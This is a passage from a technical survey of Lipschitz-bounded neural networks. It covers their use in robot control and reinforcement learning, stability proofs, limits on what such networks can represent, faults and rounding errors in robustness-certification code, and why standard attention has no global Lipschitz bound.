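Juston and colleagues compared Lipschitz-bounded networks on 121 tabular classification datasets from the UCI collection. Their own residual networks, based on the $LDL^\top$ factorisation, were 3% to 13% more accurate than SLL networks.

With so many datasets, the gain is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one benchmark. However, the gain is over SLL, so it does not show how either method compares with the sandwich layer. Tabular data also needs only dense layers, so the results may not carry over to convolutional networks.

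## Bounded networks in control and reinforcement learning

A robot's controller repeatedly reads its sensors and chooses an action, such as a motor torque. Researchers call a network that makes this choice a policy. A Lipschitz bound limits how much a sensor error can change the action, even though a policy with continuous actions has no classes or margin. If the sensors misreport the state by a distance $e$, the action of a policy $\kappa$ with bound $\gamma$ changes by at most $\gamma e$. The state often mixes quantities such as angles and speeds, so $\gamma$ depends on the units of the policy's inputs.

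The documentation of the Sydney group's package, RobustNeuralNetworks.jl, includes a sandwich network with one input, one output, two hidden layers of 16 units and a Lipschitz bound of $\gamma = 5$. If this network were used as a policy that reads one sensor, a sensor error of 0.01 would change the action by at most 0.05. The network has about 870 free parameters, compared with 321 weights and biases in an ordinary network of the same shape. The square matrices $X_k$ account for most of the difference.

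According to its documentation, RobustNeuralNetworks.jl offers only dense layers so far, so it suits policies that take input from a few sensors better than policies that take images. For tasks that need memory, it provides recurrent equilibrium networks. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) describes a successor to these networks that connects a linear system to a feed-forward network with a Lipschitz bound of 1, and trains and runs up to ten times faster.

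### The small-gain condition

A wrong action changes the robot's next state, which changes the next sensor reading and the next action. Errors can therefore grow as they travel around this loop, even if the policy has a small Lipschitz bound. The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, gives a condition that prevents this. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a signal, where a signal's size is the square root of the sum of its squared values over all time steps. As Griggs, Anderson and Lanzon (2007) state the theorem, a loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their gains is less than one.

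For a policy, the proof takes two lines. Compare a run without sensor errors to a run with errors $v$ from the same starting state, and let $\Delta u$ and $\Delta y$ be the differences in the actions and the true readings. If the robot has gain $g$ from actions to readings, then

$$\|\Delta y\| \le g \|\Delta u\|, \qquad \|\Delta u\| \le \gamma \left( \|\Delta y\| + \|v\| \right) .$$

Inserting the first inequality into the second gives, for $g\gamma < 1$,

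$$\|\Delta u\| \le \frac{\gamma}{1 - g\gamma}\, \|v\| .$$

Lecture notes from Lund University apply this argument to signals cut off at a finite time, so the proof does not have to assume that the signals stay bounded.

With $g = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 2$, the product is 0.8, so the loop is stable, but the total action error can be up to $2/0.2 = 10$ times the sensor error instead of twice. Reducing $\gamma$ to 1 lowers this factor to about 1.7. At $\gamma = 2.5$, the product reaches 1 and the theorem no longer applies.

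The system $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + 0.2u_t$ has a gain of $0.2/(1 - 0.5) = 0.4$, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability for policies with a Lipschitz constant below $1/0.4 = 2.5$. Under the policy $u = 2.5x$ the state never changes, so this limit is exact for policies that push the state away from zero. The policy $u = -6x$ exceeds the limit, but it pushes the state back toward zero and gives the stable loop $x_{t+1} = -0.7x_t$. The theorem does not cover such cases because it does not account for the direction of the action. The lecture notes from KTH (2010) give a similar example, in which the system has gain 2 and the theorem guarantees stability only for feedback slopes below $\tfrac12$, although the loop is stable under linear feedback $u = -Ky$ for every positive $K$.

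In exchange, the small-gain condition $g\gamma < 1$ keeps the loop stable under a fixed delay of any length, because such a delay doesn't change the size of a signal. Under the policy $u = -6x$, however, a one-step delay turns the loop into $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t - 1.2x_{t-1}$, which oscillates more and more strongly.

The theorem requires the robot to be stable without the policy, which rules out a pendulum balancing upright. The designer must also know the robot's gain over its whole operating range, in the same units as $\gamma$. The proof above compares two runs, so $g$ must limit differences between runs. For a linear system, this gain equals the ordinary gain. Textbook versions that follow a single run, such as KTH's, assume that the feedback is zero when its input is zero. A network with biases generally violates this assumption, but subtracting $\kappa(0)$ from its output satisfies it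 without changing the Lipschitz bound.

A linear controller can stabilise an unstable system while the network makes corrections. Wang and colleagues analysed this arrangement in a simulated spacecraft docking, where the thrusters' force could be wrong by up to 5%. They bounded the gain from thrust disturbances to the spacecraft's position and velocity. A full semidefinite test, which includes every layer of the network, gave a bound of 1.15. The small-gain test gave 1.79, even with the tightest Lipschitz bound for the network. Their own method, which keeps more information about how the network and the spacecraft interact, gave 1.23. The simpler tests are useful because the full one does not scale. In a separate example, the full test ran out of memory on a laptop at 80 layers of 50 units, while the small-gain test handled 5,000 layers.

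Signals that never die out have an infinite sum of squares, so *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) measures them by their largest value at any time instead. It also shows that if the readings provably stay within a region, the Lipschitz bound only has to hold in that region. *Neural-ESO* (2026) derives small-gain inequalities for a controller that combines a network with an observer, which estimates quantities the sensors do not measure. Under these inequalities, a smaller Lipschitz constant for the network reduces the feedback strength that the rest of the controller needs.

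### Reinforcement learning with bounded policies

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) tested whether Lipschitz bounds make such policies more robust. The first task was to swing a simulated pendulum upright and hold it there. The best policy for this task switches abruptly between pushing left and pushing right, so small errors near a switching point can reverse the torque.

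On a pendulum task, an ordinary network reached a reward of −153 and a sandwich network with $\gamma = 4$ reached −157 (closer to zero is better). The two had similar numbers of parameters, and the training settings had been tuned for the ordinary network. When Barbara and colleagues delayed the sensor readings by 0.1 seconds, only the bounded policy could still hold the pendulum upright. The same was true when they attacked the readings with a perturbation of size 0.11, which can change the bounded policy's output by at most 0.44. Over ten training runs per setting, robustness to both delays and attacks fell gradually as $\gamma$ increased, but $\gamma = 3$ was too small for good performance even without disturbances.

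The second task was the Atari game Pong, in which the policy receives the screen image as input and controls a paddle. The reward is the difference in score, at most 21. Barbara and colleagues compared four types of bounded layer on this task. The last two columns of the table give the average size of the smallest disturbance that made the policy lose. Policies that lost without any disturbance have no entry in these columns.

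| Layer | $\gamma$ | Largest sensitivity found | Reward | Random noise | Euclidean attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | none | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | 2.78 | −19.4 | – | – |
| | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 |
| AOL | 10 | 2.95 | −16.9 | – | – |
| | 100 | 17.4 | 8.9 | 23.6 | 42.3 |
| Orthogonal | 5 | 4.56 | 13.6 | 23.7 | 106 |
| | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 |
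| | 20 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 23.1 | 129 |
| | 100 | 47.0 | 20.4 | 17.1 | 54.0 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 |
| | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 |
| | 20 | 12.4 | 20.2 | 30.8 | 99.2 |
| | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 |

The sandwich policy with $\gamma = 10$ withstood Euclidean attacks more than ten times as large as the ordinary policy did, but its reward was 0.6 points lower. It was also the most robust to attacks that limit the change in each pixel, although its bound is Euclidean. Lowering $\gamma$ to 5 reduced both reward and robustness, possibly because those policies needed more training. Spectral normalisation and AOL never produced a winning policy with $\gamma$ at 20 or below. Their policies were far less sensitive than the bound allowed, as in the curve-fitting experiments.

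The sandwich layer was clearly better than orthogonal layers at $\gamma = 5$ and 10, but at 20 and 100 the orthogonal policies withstood larger Euclidean attacks. Sensitivity alone does not explain the differences in robustness. At $\gamma = 100$, the spectrally normalised and sandwich policies had almost the same measured sensitivity, yet the sandwich policy withstood attacks twice as large. A Pong policy chooses among a few moves, so, as in a classifier, its robustness also depends on how far the best move's score exceeds the others.

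These attack sizes do not certify robustness, because a better attack might succeed with smaller changes. The game is not differentiable, so the attacks maximised the change in the policy's output in each frame instead of directly minimising its score.

### Proving stability with a Lyapunov function

For systems that the small-gain theorem cannot handle, engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the target state, is positive everywhere else, and decreases as the system moves. Every trajectory that starts in a region $V \le c$ stays there, because $V$ would have to increase for it to leave. Finding such a function is hard for nonlinear systems. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train one network to represent $V$ and another to act as the controller. Their systems are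 subject to disturbances of limited size, so they require $V$ to decrease only outside a small ball around the target. The state therefore ends up near the target, but not necessarily at it.

The Lyapunov network and the controller network have Lipschitz bounds $\gamma_V$ and $\gamma_\pi$. Multiplying a Lyapunov function by a positive number gives another Lyapunov function, so in principle a small $\gamma_V$ excludes nothing. But a small $\gamma_\pi$ can make the controller too weak. In the pendulum example, with a mass of 1 kg on a rod 1 m long, the torque from gravity grows by 9.81 N·m per radian of tilt near the upright position, so a controller with $\gamma_\pi$ below 9.81 could not push back hard enough. Wei and colleagues set $\gamma_\pi$ to 38 to match or slightly exceed the strength of a standard linear controller.

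Training checks the conditions on $V$ only at sampled states. The Lipschitz bound extends these checks to the states in between. For example, if $\gamma_V = 1$ and $V$ is 0.3 at the centre of a box whose corners are 0.25 away, then $V$ is at least 0.05 throughout the box. If this lower bound is not positive, the program splits the box in two and checks each half.

To check that $V$ decreases, the program needs a Lipschitz bound for its rate of change, $\nabla V(x) \cdot f(x, \pi(x))$, where $f$ gives the system's velocity and $\pi$ is the controller. Leaving out the disturbance, this bound is

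$$H_V C_f + \gamma_V \left( C_x + \gamma_\pi C_u \right) .$$

$H_V$ bounds how fast the gradient of $V$ changes, and $C_f$ is the system's maximum speed. $C_x$ and $C_u$ bound how strongly the system's velocity depends on the state and the action. The proof therefore requires smaller boxes when $\gamma_\pi$ is larger.

Using Lipschitz bounds alone requires too many boxes when the state has many variables, so Wei and colleagues also derive bounds on the second and third derivatives of $V$ from its layers. For a two-layer sandwich network with tanh units, $\gamma_V = 1$ and $\Psi = I$, the second derivative is at most about 2.2 in any direction. The program computes the slope at the centre of a box exactly, so only the change in slope across the box remains uncertain. In the box above, this change contributes at most 0.07, and halving the box's width divides that contribution by four. Unlike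 the Lipschitz bound, the second-derivative bound depends on $\Psi$, because a smaller $\Psi$ makes the tanh units bend more sharply.

The next table gives results for two-layer sandwich networks. The verified region is a set of states that the system provably never leaves once inside, given as a share of the allowed states. The time is how long a graphics card takes to check that $V$ decreases.

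| System | State variables | Region, linear controller | Region, networks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 23.3% | 71.9% | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 50.6% | 62.1% | 1.9 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | 0.12% | 39.8% | 1.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 0.19% | 5.4% | 13 s |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | – | – | 8.4 min |
| Robot arm | 8 | – | – | 9.5 h |

For the pole on a cart, the same check did not finish within four hours when the program used only Lipschitz bounds. For the pendulum, the check was faster with Lipschitz bounds alone, taking 0.17 seconds. Halving $\gamma_V$ cut the time for the robot arm to 5.1 hours, but Wei and colleagues point out that such gains can be misleading, because a smaller $V$ with the same error tolerance makes the check less precise.

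Averaged over networks of different depths, the verified region for the pendulum was 73.8% with sandwich layers, 61.3% with orthogonal layers and 59.5% with spectral normalisation. For the pole on a cart, it was between 5.3% and 5.4% with all three.

The tolerance creates a possible gap in the proofs, because the program can accept a condition that fails by up to $10^{-6}$. For the quadrotor and the robot arm, the required rate of decrease is only $10^{-6}\|x\|$, so where $\|x\| < 1$, accepting such a failure would not prove that $V$ decreases at all. The proof is strict only if the program verifies every box without using the tolerance.

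The proofs also assume that the controller knows the exact state. With $\gamma_\pi = 38$, a sensor error of 0.01 can change the pendulum's motor torque by 0.38 N·m, nearly four times the external torque in the model. Wei and colleagues suggest filtering the measurements first. Alternatively, if the sensor error is at most $e$ and the disturbance acts in the same way as the motor torque, one could add $\gamma_\pi e$ to the assumed disturbance and repeat the proof.

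## Expressive power, rounding errors and the choice of norm

No network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 can closely approximate a steep function, such as $x^2$ between 0 and 10, where the slope reaches 20. A particular design may also exclude functions that satisfy the bound.

*Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (2020) proves that networks whose true Lipschitz constant is at most 1 can approximate, on a bounded region, every single-output function with the same bound. But the true constant is NP-hard to compute, so practical designs enforce stricter conditions that are easier to guarantee, and these can exclude some functions that satisfy the bound.

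### Limits of ReLU and MaxMin

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) studied networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activation functions, like ReLU, never decrease. It proved that if the gradient of such a network's output has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. For ReLU, this is because a unit that is off shrinks the change passing through its layer, as in the square-wave experiment.

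Such networks therefore cannot compute $|x|$, and they can compute the signed distance function only if the boundary between the classes is flat. Anil and colleagues observed that most of the ReLUs stayed active during training, which left the networks little capacity for nonlinear functions.

Their remedy was GroupSort, which preserves the length of gradients. They proved that GroupSort networks with limited weights can approximate every single-output function with a Lipschitz bound of 1 on a bounded region. The proof uses a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem with two requirements. First, for any two inputs and any two values no further apart than those inputs, some network in the family must take those values at those inputs. Second, the family must contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its networks, which GroupSort networks can compute by sorting.

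To compute the maximum of two networks, both need a copy of the input. A matrix that copies a vector has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, which exceeds the limit of 1. The proof instead limits the sum of the absolute values in each row, which copying does not increase. The proof therefore does not cover the usual networks, whose matrices have spectral norm at most 1.

Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, found a simple function that those networks cannot compute:

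$$N(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & x \le -\tfrac12 \\ -x & -\tfrac12 \le x \le \tfrac12 \\ x - 1 & x \ge \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

Prach and Lampert proved that no activation with two linear pieces is enough to represent $N$ exactly, which excludes ReLU and the absolute value, and that MaxMin is not enough either. Two nested absolute values come close. The function $\big|\,|x + \tfrac12| - 1\big| - \tfrac12$ equals $N(x)$ for all $x \ge -1.5$, but below that its slope is −1 instead of 1. They also trained networks on inputs between −3 and 3, and the results suggest that MaxMin networks cannot even approximate $N$ well on that interval.

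They then used $N$ itself as an activation, with trainable positions for its two bends. Networks with this activation can produce every piecewise linear function of one variable with a Lipschitz bound of 1. In certified image classification, it was competitive with MaxMin, so the missing functions are probably not the main limit on accuracy there.

### Residual and sandwich networks

Residual layers can make up for some of ReLU's weakness. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, considered layers of the form

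$$x - \tau W^\top \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad \|W\| \le 1, \quad 0 \le \tau \le 2 ,$$

which include the convex potential layer (CPL). With $\tau = 2$, $b = 0$ and $W = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}[-1 \ \ 1]$, the layer turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into their maximum and minimum, so it computes MaxMin with a ReLU. Murari and colleagues proved that networks of these layers, with unlimited width and depth, can approximate every function with one output and a bound of 1 on a bounded region.

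However, the theorem only requires the whole network to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which is hard to enforce. It puts no separate limit on the first matrix, which maps the input to the hidden units. In practice, networks limit this matrix's norm to 1, and Murari and colleagues point out that their theorem does not cover that case. Brau and colleagues therefore go too far when they treat the theorem as evidence that a residual connection makes CPL and SLL expressive enough.

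Murari and colleagues also propose a network with an explicit limit on every matrix. For $d$ inputs, it needs only $d + 3$ hidden values per layer: $d$ to carry a copy of the input, two to hold the numbers to compare, and one to store an intermediate result. Individual matrices can have a spectral norm above 1, but the whole network still has a Lipschitz bound of 1. The theorem for this network also covers only a single output. For several outputs, as in most classifiers, they prove an approximation result only for networks that may exceed the bound.

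Wang and Manchester's completeness theorem for LBDNs describes which weights are possible, but not which functions the networks can approximate. Prach and Lampert's theorem gives a partial answer to the second question for networks with ReLU activations.

On bounded inputs, a ReLU sandwich network can compute everything that a MaxMin network with norm-1 matrices can, although it may need more units. To sort $x$ and $y$, one can rotate them into $(x+y)/\sqrt2$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt2$, take the absolute value of the second number and rotate back. The two-unit network for $|x|$ computes the absolute value, and a ReLU with a large bias passes the first number through unchanged.

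A ReLU sandwich network also cannot do more than these MaxMin networks. With ReLU, the layer simplifies to $2A^\top\sigma(Bh + c)$, where $c$ is a rescaled bias. Let $U$ be the transpose of $[A \ \ B]$, so its columns are orthonormal, and put zeros in front of $h$ to form $z = (0, h)$. Then $U^\top z = Bh$, and the layer's output is the first part of

$$2U\sigma(U^\top z + c) - z = U\,|U^\top z + c| - (I - UU^\top)z + Uc ,$$

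because $2\max(0,t) = t + |t|$. The right-hand side contains only absolute values, constants and linear steps that preserve length. Adding the zeros and keeping only part of the result cannot increase distances either.

Prach and Lampert's theorem therefore applies, so no ReLU sandwich network with $\gamma = 1$ computes $N$ on the whole line, although $N$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The same calculation works for CPL networks whose first matrix has norm 1. It does not cover tanh or determine how closely a sandwich network can approximate $N$ on a bounded interval.

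A larger $\gamma$ removes the obstacle. Every ordinary ReLU network satisfies the semidefinite condition when $\gamma$ equals the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices, so an LBDN with that $\gamma$ can reproduce it. However, the guaranteed Lipschitz bound is then larger than the target function's own Lipschitz constant.

### What a small bound costs

In regression, a small $\gamma$ can make large errors unavoidable. If the target is $3x$ for inputs between −1 and 1, a network with $\gamma = 1$ must have an error of at least 2 at one or both endpoints. The same limit applies to a controller that needs a strong response.

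Classifiers escape this limit, because rescaling the scores leaves the predictions unchanged. *Pay attention to your loss* concludes from this that bounded classifiers need not lose accuracy. Suppose every input in class $P$ is at least a distance $\varepsilon$ from every input in class $Q$. The function

$$f(x) = \tfrac12 \big( \mathrm{dist}(x, Q) - \mathrm{dist}(x, P) \big)$$

has a Lipschitz bound of 1, because neither distance can change by more than $x$ does. It is at least $\varepsilon/2$ on $P$ and at most $-\varepsilon/2$ on $Q$. It therefore classifies every input correctly, with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon/2$.

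The paper also tests how much a bounded network can fit in practice. One network reached 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which it could only memorise. Another learned a boundary in the shape of a Koch snowflake, a curve with very fine corners. These experiments show that the networks can fit training data, but not that they are accurate on new images.

Part of the accuracy gap comes from the loss function. The paper multiplies the scores by a number $\tau$ before computing cross-entropy, which has the same effect as raising $\gamma$. In a small example, each class had two clusters, one with 90% of its points and one with 10%. With a low $\tau$, the network treated the smaller clusters as noise, while a high $\tau$ made it fit them. With a well-chosen loss, a small bounded network without residual connections reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Such settings improve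 accuracy but reduce certified radii.

Robustness is also hard to achieve without a Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues cite a scaling law for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 that has accuracy under attack levelling off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take around $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the best current network used. The evidence thus suggests a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in training rather than a fixed limit on accuracy imposed by a small $\gamma$.

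### Faults in certification code

A certificate is a theorem about real numbers, but the program that computes it may contain mistakes. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three faults in the published code for Leino and colleagues' GloRo networks, each of which could lead it to certify predictions that an attacker can change.

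The most damaging fault affected layers with small weights. The code estimated spectral norms by power iteration, as in spectral normalisation, and rescaled the vector to length 1 after every round. It added a small constant to the length to avoid dividing by zero. When the vector was very short, this constant made the estimated norm too low.

Tobler and colleagues demonstrated the fault on an ordinary digit classifier. They rescaled two of its layers in opposite directions, which left the true Lipschitz constant almost unchanged. The code then reported that 9,842 of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and certified at radius 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of them.

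The second fault was that when all the scores were equal, the code certified the prediction at every radius, although the smallest change could break the tie. The third was that floating-point rounding made the computed Lipschitz bound exactly zero for extremely small weights, so the code certified every prediction at any radius.

Power iteration can underestimate a norm even when it is implemented correctly, because its estimate approaches the norm from below. For $W = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.9)$, starting from the vector $(1, 1)$, the estimate after five rounds is 0.990, while the true norm is 1. If ten layers had the same error, the product of the estimates would be 0.90 and the certified radii would be 11% too large. The estimate may never reach the true norm if the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction that $W$ stretches most.

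Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration instead, which approaches the norm from above. It starts with $M_0 = W$, repeatedly computes $M_{i+1} = M_i^\top M_i$, and uses the bound

$$\|W\| \le \|M_n\|_F^{1/2^n} .$$

Each step squares the singular values, so the largest soon dominates the sum inside the Frobenius norm. For $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.9)$, five steps give a bound less than 0.002% above the true norm.

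They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. It computes with exact fractions and tracks the error whenever it rounds a number. For a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 128 units, computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes, and each prediction then took about 8 milliseconds to certify. The program certified 95.74% of the test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the GloRo code on the same network. For a larger CIFAR-10 network, computing the bounds took 19 hours.

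The proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as given and covers only dense ReLU networks without biases. It also assumes that the network itself computes with real numbers, while the network in use runs in floating-point arithmetic.

### Rounding in a sandwich network

A sandwich layer's Lipschitz bound follows from the equation $AA^\top + BB^\top = I$, so the code doesn't need to estimate a norm by power iteration, which could make the bound too low. Adding a small constant to prevent division by zero when rescaling the free parameters $X$ and $Y$ does not invalidate the bound either. The constant changes $X$ and $Y$ slightly, but the Cayley transform gives valid matrices for any values.

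Rounding affects the Cayley transform because the computer inverts $I + Z$ only approximately. Suppose the computed matrices satisfy $AA^\top + BB^\top = I + E$, where the error $E$ has spectral norm $\eta$. The proof then bounds the layer's Lipschitz constant by $1 + \eta$ instead of 1. With $\eta = 10^{-5}$ in each of ten layers, the network's bound rises and certified radii shrink by about 0.01%.

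The error is usually small because $(I+Z)^{-1}$ has norm at most 1. The inverse becomes inaccurate only when $Z$ is very large or the arithmetic has few digits. Brau and colleagues raise the concern about few digits for LipNeXt, which trains in 16-bit arithmetic. For a sandwich network, the designer can check the stored matrices after training. The Frobenius norm of $AA^\top + BB^\top - I$, computed with enough digits, is an upper limit on $\eta$, and multiplying $\gamma$ by $1 + \eta$ for each layer corrects the bound. The scalings by $\Psi$ and $\Psi^{-1}$ need a similar check because rounding can keep them from cancelling exactly.

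Running the network adds rounding errors to the scores. If every computed score is within $\rho$ of its exact value, the gap between two scores can be wrong by $2\rho$ at the original input and by another $2\rho$ at the perturbed one. A safe certificate at radius $\varepsilon$ therefore requires

$$M > \sqrt2\,\gamma\varepsilon + 4\rho ,$$

where $M$ is the computed margin. With $\rho = 10^{-5}$, this affects only predictions that barely pass the test.

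Mistakes like the one with ties can occur in any certification code, whichever layers the network uses. Tobler and colleagues' certifier would not solve this for LBDNs in its current form, because it multiplies the spectral norms of the weight matrices. For Wang and Manchester's curve-fitting network with $\gamma = 1$, multiplying these norms would give a bound about 66 times too large.

### Distances other than Euclidean

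Many attacks limit the change in each pixel value instead of the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common limit is 8/255. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length

$$\tfrac{8}{255} \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74 .$$

This is about 12 times the usual test radius of 36/255, or 0.14. With $\gamma = 1$, a certificate against all such attacks would need a margin of 2.46, compared with 0.20 for the usual radius. The problem is worse for larger images, because the length is proportional to the square root of the number of values in the image.

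Converting a guarantee in the other direction is just as wasteful. A guarantee against changes of up to 8/255 in every value covers Euclidean perturbations only up to length 8/255, because an attacker could put the whole change into one value.

A network can instead have a Lipschitz bound on the largest change in any value. Anil and colleagues achieved this by limiting the sum of the absolute values in each row of a weight matrix to at most 1. Brau and colleagues' general formula then gives a certified radius of $M/(2\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ now limits the largest change in any score. Anil and colleagues' printed condition, $M > \gamma\varepsilon/2$, is too weak by a factor of four. For the two scores $x$ and $-x$ at $x = 1$, the bound is 1 and the margin is 2, so their condition would certify any radius below 4, even though a change of −1.5 reverses the prediction.

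The sandwich layer has no equally simple version for this distance. Its proof relies on matrices with orthonormal rows, which cannot increase Euclidean length but can increase the largest entry. For example, a 45-degree rotation can turn $(1, 1)$ into $(\sqrt2, 0)$. Some robustness may carry over in practice, as it did for the sandwich policies in Pong, but the Euclidean certificate does not prove it.

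Many changes that a person would hardly notice are large in both distances. For example, if a 32-by-32 image has a black left half and a white right half, moving the edge by one pixel changes 96 values by 1. The Euclidean distance is 9.8, about 70 times the usual radius. Rotations and changes of viewpoint can also alter many pixels at once. Changes of content are no easier to cover, since turning even one white pixel black moves the image a distance of 1.73. A certificate at the usual radius covers none of these cases.

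Other kinds of input need other distances. For text, Brau and colleagues use edit distance, the number of characters or tokens an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. Their method bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to this distance, so a single run of the network is enough to certify how many edits the prediction can withstand.

### Why standard attention has no global bound

An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. These weights depend on products of the tokens, so they change with the input, whereas the weight matrices in an LBDN are fixed once training ends.

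Three tokens with one number each are enough to show the problem. Let their values be $0$, $R$ and $-R$, and set all the trainable weights to 1. The first token's output is

$$y_1 = \frac{\sum_j e^{x_1 x_j} x_j}{\sum_j e^{x_1 x_j}} .$$

At $x_1 = 0$ all three tokens have equal weight and the output is 0. A slight increase in $x_1$ shifts weight from $-R$ to $R$, and the derivative of $y_1$ with respect to $x_1$ is $(1 + 2R^2)/3$. This is 67 for $R = 10$ and 6,667 for $R = 100$. Since $R$ can be as large as we like, no single $\gamma$ holds for all inputs.

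If the inputs are bounded, the layer has a finite Lipschitz constant, though it may be very large. Brau and colleagues describe a version of the layer that replaces the products with negative squared distances, which gives a Lipschitz bound that worsens as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer instead uses a scaled cosine similarity, and it also replaces the usual layer normalisation, whose sensitivity grows without limit as a token's entries become nearly equal. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.
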